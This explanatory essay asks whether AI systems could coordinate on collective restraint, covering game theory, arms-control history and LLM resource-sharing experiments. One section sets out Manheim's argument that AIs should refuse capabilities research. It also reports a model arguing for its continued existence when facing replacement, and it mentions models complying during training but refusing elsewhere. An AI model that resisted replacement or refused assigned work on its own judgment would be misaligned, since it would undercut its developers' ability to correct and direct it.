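# Could AI systems coordinate on collective restraint better or worse than humans?

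## What collective restraint is and why it is hard

Collective restraint is when several actors each hold back from something that would benefit them individually, because they would all be worse off if everyone did it. Fishers who share a bay practise it when each catches fewer fish than they could, and states practise it when they give up a class of weapon. In 2026, many of the people who build AI want it for their own industry, where companies are racing to produce more capable systems. Humans have a mixed record at collective restraint. AI systems do a growing share of the work that such restraint would have to cover, including AI research, and some writers have begun to ask whether these systems could coordinate on restraint better or worse than people can. The answer depends on why restraint is hard for any actor.

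Collective restraint is a narrow kind of cooperation in which each party contributes by not doing something. When two firms build a bridge together, each can watch the other's progress, and neither gets a bridge if one stops work. With restraint, outsiders can't easily tell whether a party is holding back, and a party that breaks the agreement gains an advantage while the others still comply. Calling something restraint doesn't imply that it is good. Companies that each limit their output to keep prices high are practicing collective restraint, usually called collusion, which means coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of people outside the agreement.

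An actor can also hold back alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes individual from collective "capability restraint" in AI development. Without anyone's consent, a developer ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by using the spare months for safety work, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

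A lone actor can do little through restraint. A developer in the lead can slow down only until its rivals catch up, and if it drops out, the others continue to create the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is likely necessary.

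### Two games

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the problem of collective restraint. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (hold back for the common benefit) or defect (take the individually tempting action). If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

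If a lone defector gets 1 instead of 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Defecting is still the best reply to a defector, but cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, so the game has two equilibria, a good one where both cooperate and a bad one where both defect. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A hunter may go after a hare out of doubt about the other rather than greed. Trust is therefore enough to solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

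### A race between two countries

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks this can make the situation look worse than it is, and offers a simple model in which two countries can each rush to build superintelligent AI. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the two.

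Carlsmith puts no values on these outcomes, but some illustrative ones make it possible to work out the game. Let extinction be worth 0, an order that you lead 1, an order that the rival leads 0.5 and a shared order 0.75. If both countries rush, let a coin-flip decide who is first. Then:

- rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- holding back alone is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- both holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675
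- both rushing is worth the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35

This is a stag hunt, because you do better to rush if your rival rushes (0.35 against 0.2) and to hold back if your rival holds back (0.675 against 0.5). With these values, holding back is better if you think the rival is more than about 46% likely to hold back too. That threshold is not demanding, which lends some support to Carlsmith's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies. Leaders who declare that the other side will obviously race give it a reason to do so, while credibly showing that they are willing to hold back makes mutual restraint more likely.

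Suppose instead that each country trusts its own engineers so much that it puts the risk from its own rush at only 20%, but still puts the risk from its rival's at 60%. Rushing alone now looks worth 0.8, which is more than the 0.675 from joint restraint. Both rushing looks worth 0.5, which is less than joint restraint but more than holding back alone. This change in belief turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology is the same.

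| What one player gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Race, own risk 50% | Race, own risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects alone | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates alone | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The switch happens where a country puts its own risk at 32.5%. Informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the gap between 20% and 50%, so disagreement about risk can decide which game the players are in. The players may even be in different games. If one country puts the risk at 20% and the other at 50%, the first rushes whatever the other does, and the second, foreseeing this, does best to rush as well.

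Carlsmith also describes an actor who does not believe in the danger at all, and who would not want a deal even if everyone else kept it. If every extinction risk in the illustrative values is set to zero, the outcome is worth 0.75 whether both actors rush or both hold back, so mutual restraint has no benefit. On the other hand, two simultaneous rushes might add to each other's danger. If that lowered the value of both rushing below 0.2, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

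### The most optimistic actor decides

Collective restraint can fail even when no one is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. All twenty care only about the common good. Nineteen judge that spraying would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and sprays, cooling the planet for everyone. As a historical example, they cite the grazier Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so but had not.

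The unilateralist's curse arises because each actor's estimate of an initiative's value equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1, so nobody should act. A single actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a benefit. The chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about half for four actors and 97% for twenty. The average estimate of a large group tends to be good, but when any one actor can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise as the group grows.

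Actors who understand their position can correct for it without communicating. Each should estimate what the initiative is worth on the assumption that everyone else has judged it too harmful. In one version of the model, each actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. This takes some sophistication and a rough idea of how many other actors there are.

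The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory's ratification. Joint restraint can therefore fail because one holdout keeps it from starting or because one optimist breaks it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting without general consent. In the model itself, having many independent actors helps whenever the initiative is a good one, because somebody will notice that it is good.

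### What restraint needs

Collective restraint therefore has five requirements. The first two are a shared wish for restraint and communication. Enough actors must prefer everyone holding back to everyone going ahead, and they must be able to learn that others feel the same and agree on exactly what each will give up. In a stag hunt, communication may be nearly all that is missing. In a prisoner's dilemma, communication alone changes little, because cheap talk (free, nonbinding messages) leaves the payoffs unchanged.

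There the players need commitment, a way to bind their future conduct that others have good reason to believe will hold. They need verification, a way to establish what an actor is, will do or has done without relying on its word. And they need enforcement, a penalty for whoever defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, so a penalty of more than 1 point makes cooperating the better choice if defectors are always caught. The penalty must be larger when verification is less reliable. If monitors catch only half of all defections, it has to exceed 2 points.

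Somebody has to provide the rules, monitoring and sanctions, which is a problem of its own. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, which many people share and where each person's use leaves less for the others. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, points out that new rules benefit every user, including those who did not help make them. Making the rules is therefore a second dilemma, on top of the original one of limiting use, and providing monitoring and sanctions is a third. If people cannot solve the first, the conventional theory gives no reason to expect them to solve the other two.

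### The human record

People do solve problems of collective restraint. Ostrom reports an analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a national agency. The farmers' systems were in better physical condition, delivered more water and produced more food, although many had headworks made of mud, trees and stones. Who governed a system explained more of the difference than its size, terrain or number of farmers. Such arrangements can also last. Haller et al. describe Swiss organisations of commoners that have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

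Ostrom accepted that users of a shared resource sometimes fail to manage it. The California sardine fishery collapsed, and much tropical forest is gone. In Ostrom's account, self-government is more likely where the resource is small and predictable and easily obtained indicators show its condition, and where the users depend on it, understand it in the same way, care about the future, trust one another and may set their own rules. A user will back new rules only if the expected gain outweighs the time, effort and money needed to negotiate them, change habits and keep monitoring. AI development meets few of these conditions. Its pace is hard to predict, it is global, and the participants do not understand the danger in the same way. But Ostrom's comparison also implies that anything that makes negotiation and monitoring easier would make restraint worthwhile in more cases.

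Chemical disarmament is a partial success for collective restraint. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that it had verified the destruction of all chemical weapons stockpiles declared by member states. Four countries remain outside the convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Verifying declared stockpiles also cannot reveal undeclared ones.

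The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted that provision from the final text, according to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union signed the ban, which had no inspections, just as it was beginning a massive expansion of its offensive programme, which became by far the largest any nation has undertaken, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Two treaties are too few to prove that inspection made the difference, and a laboratory is also easier to hide than a warehouse of munitions.

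The race between AI companies is the newest case. On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable models published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They write that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing development across the whole frontier. Notebookcheck stresses that the signatories were not asking for an immediate stop, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as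 companies.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the statement itself does not settle whether it is one. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on signing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in which everyone expects the others not to cooperate. The two differ in whether a company would stay slow if it knew that all its rivals had slowed down, and no company has yet been in that position.

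Of the five requirements, the industry has made the most progress on wanting restraint and talking about it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, but it commits nobody to anything. On verification, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The companies cannot provide enforcement themselves. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination among them are legally difficult without government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation to slow development but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Enforcement between countries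 is harder still because there is no government above them.

The idea that AI systems might be better than humans at collective restraint began with doubt about whether they would join the race to build more capable AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved system would threaten the original much as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. In 2025, David Manheim extended this argument to coordination. He suggested that humanity could stop building ever more capable AI but seems likely to fail, whereas AI systems may have different abilities or incentives.

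## Would AI systems want restraint, and whose wishes would they follow?

AI systems might hold back from building more capable AI because their own goals give them a reason to, which is the case Salib and Manheim have in mind, or because the people they work for want them to. Most AI agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, so an AI's own reasons for restraint may have little effect if its principal wants to race.

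### Why a successor might be a threat

Salib begins with the standard argument that advanced AI could be dangerous to humans. A system of any ability can have any goal, so a very capable one won't necessarily have good goals. Nearly every goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and to acquire resources and power. Alignment is also hard, meaning it is hard to get a system's goals to match its maker's. People who accept this argument have usually assumed that an AI able to improve itself would do so at once, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib points out that the argument doesn't depend on the maker being human, so it applies equally to an AI that builds a smarter one.

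Salib's example is an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a successor (a more capable AI system that an existing one helps to build, or turns itself into) to collect steel. The successor starts taking apart the hardware that the paper-clip AI runs on, and destroys the paper-clip AI when it tries to intervene and disable the successor. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" such outcomes, but the argument depends only on systems that plan toward goals acting as if they feared them.

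The paper-clip AI could try giving the successor its own goal instead. If that goal is to maximise the clips it makes itself, a stronger successor with a copy of the goal would compete with it for metal. The AI could avoid this by linking both systems to a single reward signal, so that a clip from either counts for both. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

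In the same way, the paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor finds that casting is faster and learns to value that instead. The successor would make more clips, but its maker would see it as wasting metal. The maker also couldn't simply copy its attachment to bending into the successor. Unlike a reward function, which is readable code, learned goals are spread across billions of parameters. To find them, the maker would have to understand what happens inside a neural network, which is also one of the main obstacles humans face in alignment.

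An AI that understood all this would wait until it could align its successor. Salib adds that AIs could keep to such a pause together more easily than humans, because they might be few, be copies of one another or read one another's code.

### Which ability comes first

An AI that doesn't recognise a danger won't be deterred by it. Salib therefore considers three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system. The AI's behaviour depends on which of the six possible orders it acquires them in.

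| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves without pausing | High |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits from the start | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits from the start | Low |
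| Alignment, risk recognition, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk recognition | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects easier abilities to arrive first, and thinks recognising the risk is the easiest. An AI only has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. An AI that sets out to improve itself needs that awareness and the skill to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Alignment is harder still, because there are far more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. Anyone looking for an aligned design will probably find many unaligned ones first.

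Humans fit this ranking, since most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fit it too. It could explain why one AI might endanger another but was not very good at machine-learning research. Salib therefore predicted that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. Humans would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before the AIs did.

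Salib thinks the table's more alarming rows are less worrying than they first appear. Alignment is likely to arrive before self-improvement only if it is the easier problem. Humans can already improve AI, so if alignment is easier, they would probably solve it soon too. This reasoning does not apply to the first row, where the danger remains moderate or high.

The ranking is plausible for a single agent that improves itself on purpose, but an agent can recognise a danger and still not act on it. Salib's own evidence shows that many of the people building AI understand the argument and continue. Salib also accepts that people could improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own goals. Such systems would have no reason to stop, and Salib calls this possibility a serious danger.

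### Gans's model and Manheim's appeal

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a "jungle" economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak. Humans have strengths between 0 and 1, and a human of strength *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). A paper-clip AI starts with no strength but can acquire any strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). It then takes the resources of every human weaker than *y*, which leaves it with

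∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

to turn into paper clips. A little more strength brings in *f*(*y*) and costs *c*′(*y*). If the gain is greater than the cost at every level, the AI keeps growing stronger until it has everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Such a specialist would be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would want its resources. It would spend everything on gaining more power, so no more clips would be made. An AI that pursues anything other than power will therefore never switch on one that pursues power. It will still switch on research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them.

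That exception limits what we can learn from the model about an AI race, which is largely a race in research. Gans's AI refrains from seizing power but does not slow research at all. Gans also leaves open whether an AI could improve as a single system while binding its later self to its original goals. If it could, the AI in the model would again take everything. Salib calls Gans's assumptions highly debatable and tries to do without them. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain-language version of Gans's argument, says the greater danger is that a human gives an AI the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds.

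Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, addresses near-future AI systems directly. He tells them that capabilities research is "just creating future replacements" rather than improving themselves, and that the company will discard each model once it has a better one. He also expects developers to try to give each new generation the goals they want at the time. They will probably fail, he says, but the new model is still unlikely to share the goals of the model that did the research. Manheim argues that even an AI indifferent to humans should worry, because unchecked competition could leave AI systems almost as badly off as people.

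People find this reasoning natural when they put themselves in an AI's place. One participant in a tabletop exercise about advanced AI recalled that the players acting as misaligned AIs refused to begin rapid self-improvement because they did not expect to control the result. Those players were human, so AI systems might choose differently.

### Where the argument may fail

An AI may not need a successor to improve. It could run more copies of itself, use better tools and faster chips, train narrow systems to help it, or change itself in small steps and keep a backup of each version. Salib sees problems with several of these options. A copy whose goal refers to itself would compete with the original, and a large group of copies might act against its members' goals, as large organisations often do. Faster hardware is safer, but an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which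 people would notice. A very large gain in speed could also change the AI's priorities. Backups may not help, since a system whose goals had changed would not want the old ones restored.

I don't think these answers are enough. An AI could delete each copy when its task is done and forbid copies from copying themselves, which would leave little time for the copies' goals to drift apart. Salib replies that safe improvements are less likely to transform what an AI can do, but also warns that millions of human-level AIs working together could amount to a superintelligence. If so, an AI could far exceed human ability without building a system whose goals it had reason to distrust.

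Alignment may also be easier for an AI than for a human. An AI can study its own program and perhaps the training process that produced it. When it first becomes a top researcher, the best known method for building a capable AI will be roughly the one its developer used, so the same methods may well produce similar systems. Salib's point about unreadable goals still applies, but it is weaker for an AI that starts from itself and makes small changes. Some readers of Manheim's post added that alignment might be only slightly too hard for humans, in which case a slightly smarter machine could solve it and the pause would be short. Manheim answered that if an AI solves alignment instead of doing its assigned capabilities research, his argument has succeeded.

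An AI also might not mind being replaced. Salib's argument requires the AI to have goals that a bad successor would frustrate, though not an instinct for survival. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task has little to lose. One that expects its successor to share its values may even welcome being replaced. And an AI that expects its developer to delete it soon cannot keep things as they are by refusing, so it may prefer to gamble on a successor.

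Even an AI that does mind may reason that if it refuses to build a successor, a rival's AI will build one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the present situation is worth 1 to the AI, a successor that shares its goals is worth 3, and a successor that does not is worth 0. The AI has a 20% chance of passing on its goals if it builds the successor itself, and a 10% chance if another system does. Building is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If nobody else would build the successor, refusing is worth 1, so the AI should refuse. If somebody else certainly would, refusing is worth only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it should build. With these values, refusing is better only if the chance of somebody else building the successor is below about 57%.

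Two such AIs at rival companies would be in a stag hunt, because each would rather refuse to build if the other also refuses. If both build and a coin flip decides who is first, each has an expected payoff of 0.45, which is better than refusing alone. Salib suspects that humans developing AI may be in a stag hunt too. So an AI's interest in its own goals does not remove the collective problem, and may recreate it among the AIs.

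More hopefully, AIs might come to agree about the danger more readily than humans, who race partly because they disagree about whether it is real. If it is, AIs should become surer of it as they grow more capable, while human judgement stays much the same. AIs could also do more than refuse, such as helping people negotiate a treaty. But developers favour AIs that are productive researchers, and an AI is likely to be more productive if it believes that its current alignment methods work. Competition could therefore select for convenient beliefs in AIs, much as it does in people.

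### What current models do

AI models already do much of the work of building their successors, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

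Anthropic published these figures with a warning that AI systems might soon design and build their successors with little human help, though it said "we are not there yet". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied that they show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". If people still direct the work, the figures do not refute Salib, who made a prediction about AIs that could improve themselves on their own initiative. They count more against Manheim, who hoped that models would refuse to help at all. But he expected his argument to fail with current systems, which he thought lacked agency and had limited autonomy.

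Some models express a view about being replaced. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means of persuasion when they were available. The later Claude Opus 5 expressed a preference to be consulted about the training of its successor, according to the software vendor MindStudio's summary of the model's system card. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's tests and behaviour.

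Salib's argument predicts that an AI would object most to a successor with different values, and the Opus 4 result weakly supports this. The support is weak because models learn from a great deal of human writing about machines that do not want to be switched off. A model could also want a say in how its successor turns out and still want to build it. Neither result measures whether a model would decline to work on a successor, or whether it favours slowing AI development. A better test would be to give a model real research tasks and check whether it refuses more often when the resulting system would not share its values.

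### Acting for a principal

Models may help to build their successors because their developers want them to. An agent that does exactly what its principal wants takes on the principal's incentives. If two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and each sends a perfectly obedient agent, the agents face the same dilemma, however clever they are. Salib's argument therefore applies to AIs whose goals differ from their developers'. The better a company aligns an AI with the company's own interests, the less the AI will hold back when the company wants to race.

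An agent's own values might lead it to refuse. But Manheim concedes that AI companies control most of the environment their models operate in. They can punish refusal, or keep trying until they have a model that complies. Company leaders under pressure from competitors might find it easier to train away an AI's objection to the next model than to act on it. Training may not remove the objection completely, since a model that recognises when it is being trained could learn to comply during training and still refuse elsewhere. But developers can also watch for half-hearted work with methods that safety researchers design to catch sabotage.

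Competition may remove restraint even if nobody intends it, because companies keep the models that perform well and customers buy the agents that earn them money. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, simulated this kind of selection with four recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, under three styles of prompt. Populations of twelve agents then played 1,000-round matches. The simulation repeatedly replaced agents with copies of others, favouring high scorers, until only one attitude remained.

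When the three attitudes began in equal numbers and nobody made mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive agents took over in only 2% to 27% of runs. But when eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would have done so in 67% by chance alone, so selection gave the cooperators little or no help. Competition can therefore favour restraint, but mostly when cooperators are common at the start and agents do not make mistakes. The matches were also long enough for players to punish defectors, whereas a company that has lost a race to superintelligence may not have time to do so.

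### Do people delegate restraint?

Principals also choose how their agents behave, and they might ask for more restraint than they would show themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. Players each kept 20 if they all paid an equal share of the target, but could expect only 4 on average if nobody paid. A player did best by paying nothing while the others reached the target.

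Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents to play for them, or programmed an agent by setting how much it would give in response to the others' contributions. Eight of the 12 human groups reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups that chose agents and 7 of the 8 that programmed them. The samples are small, and two more successes among the human groups would have nearly closed the gap. Still, fewer participants than a model of human play predicted chose the agent that never contributed. The researchers suggest that an agent works as a commitment device because its owner cannot change course mid-game out of temptation or anger at others' selfishness.

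However, an earlier report on the experiment, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), found that most delegators would rather play the next game themselves than delegate again.

A larger experiment by much the same team did not repeat the success. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into 115 groups of four, with a target of 80. They lowered the risk of losing everything to 50%, so a group that contributed nothing could expect to keep as much as one whose members all contributed a fair share. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that programmed agents reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves. The gap was widest when players could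 choose among five amounts instead of three. In that version, about half of the groups that programmed agents succeeded, compared with 91% of the others.

Delegators' groups failed because their contributions were imprecise, not because delegators were more selfish. Delegators contributed more often than people who played for themselves, and after a failure they raised their contributions in a second game. But some of their groups contributed far more than the target, while others fell just short. People playing for themselves could see the total and adjust, while delegators couldn't change the program until the game ended. A more capable agent could adjust for itself, so this weakness may come from the simple agents in the experiment rather than from delegation itself.

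Newer results are less encouraging about people's motives. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are studying delegation in four games, in a study planned for 3,200 participants. People instruct their agents by writing rules, setting goals, choosing training data or prompting a large language model. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports in its first findings that delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. But it lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, where each player would rather leave a shared job to the other but both lose if nobody does it. Participants were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more money than playing for themselves.

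RC Trust gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The fall in the stag hunt is the most worrying for collective restraint, because trust alone should be enough for players to cooperate in that game. Earlier research was also divided. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites some studies in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent and others in which delegation led to selfishness and cheating. Whether delegation helps seems to depend on the game, the agent and what the principal hopes to gain.

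Restraint also depends on how people treat somebody else's agent. In a large online experiment with two-player games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions. People showed no such drop when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tested groups of three people and three agents, and 11 of 16 reached the target, about the same share as the all-human groups. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people believed that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had given very slightly more.

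## How readily current models hold back

Principals rarely specify how much of a shared resource their agents may take, so the agents' default behavior matters a lot. Researchers study this behavior with games in which LLM agents (large language models that take actions toward a goal) can defect without breaking any rule. To do well, an agent must be inclined to hold back and must work out how much restraint is enough.

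### Five fishers and a lake

Several of these games use a common-pool resource that renews itself, such as a fishery, which users can harvest indefinitely if they leave enough to regrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this kind, a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months, and the instructions favour neither greed nor cooperation.

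If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* tons between them, the next month starts with 2(*h* − *x*) tons. The stock shrinks if they take more than half of it. From a full lake, they can take 50 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 10 tons each, which gives every agent 120 tons over the year.

If each agent takes 11 tons a month instead, the first catch of 55 leaves 45 tons, which double to 90. The third month starts with 70 tons and the fourth with 30, which the agents then use up. Each agent ends with 39 tons instead of 120. Even if only one agent takes one extra ton a month, and nobody adjusts, the lake runs dry in the sixth month.

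An agent still gains by taking the extra ton if all five agents share the cut needed to refill the lake. When one agent takes it from a full lake, the next month starts with 98 tons, so the group has to catch 2 tons less than usual, or 0.4 tons each. The agent that took the extra ton gains 0.6 tons overall, and the other four lose 1.6 tons between them.

### Early failures and later successes

Most models did badly in 2024. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen of them on the lake game and on two mathematically equivalent games about a pasture and a polluted river. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the others never did, and the smaller models usually ruined the resource in the first month, before they had a chance to talk.

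Discussion helped the four most successful models reduce overuse, although nothing they said was binding. When the researchers removed their monthly discussions, overuse rose by about 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

The researchers also tried universalisation, a form of moral reasoning that asks "what if everybody did that?" People reason this way about shared resources, and Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites research in which children's moral judgements fitted this reasoning. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average.

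That sentence contained the sustainable amount, so it may have helped the models with the arithmetic as much as with the ethics. Many of them needed help with the arithmetic. When the researchers asked them individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time, and the models that did best at this also made their resources last longest. Poor planning probably explains much of what looked like greed in 2024.

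Later work supports this. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing game, with three runs for most models. The newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake healthy all year with no special prompt, and its agents caught an average of 119.4 tons each out of a possible 120. The small GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but played perfectly when given the universalisation sentence. The oldest and smallest models gained little or nothing from it.

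Restraint also broke down in some groups that included less restrained agents. In the original GovSim study, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished at first, then cut back after the others talked to it, and the fish stock survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, the stock survived only one run in three.

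### Scarcity and impatience

AI models in 2026 can still exhaust a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model managed electricity for four users who had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each user needed about 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve could hold 60 kWh, started at 30, and refilled fastest when half full.

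The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. Their prompt included an instruction to keep their own supply going throughout the run and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

The researchers then varied how quickly the reserve refilled. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it healthy. When it could replace only 9.17 kWh, the reserve was almost empty within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. More than 90% of the shortage came in the second half of the run, so it fell on the agents that had caused it.

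The agents could have avoided this with small savings. Leaving aside wear and storage losses, the group had to save 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a night, which is less than half a kWh per agent out of a nightly demand of 10. The GPT agents came close, with requests in the first 12 rounds that exceeded the fastest possible refill rate by only 4% on average. But as in the lake, a small excess was enough to exhaust the supply, and all ten of their runs emptied the reserve.

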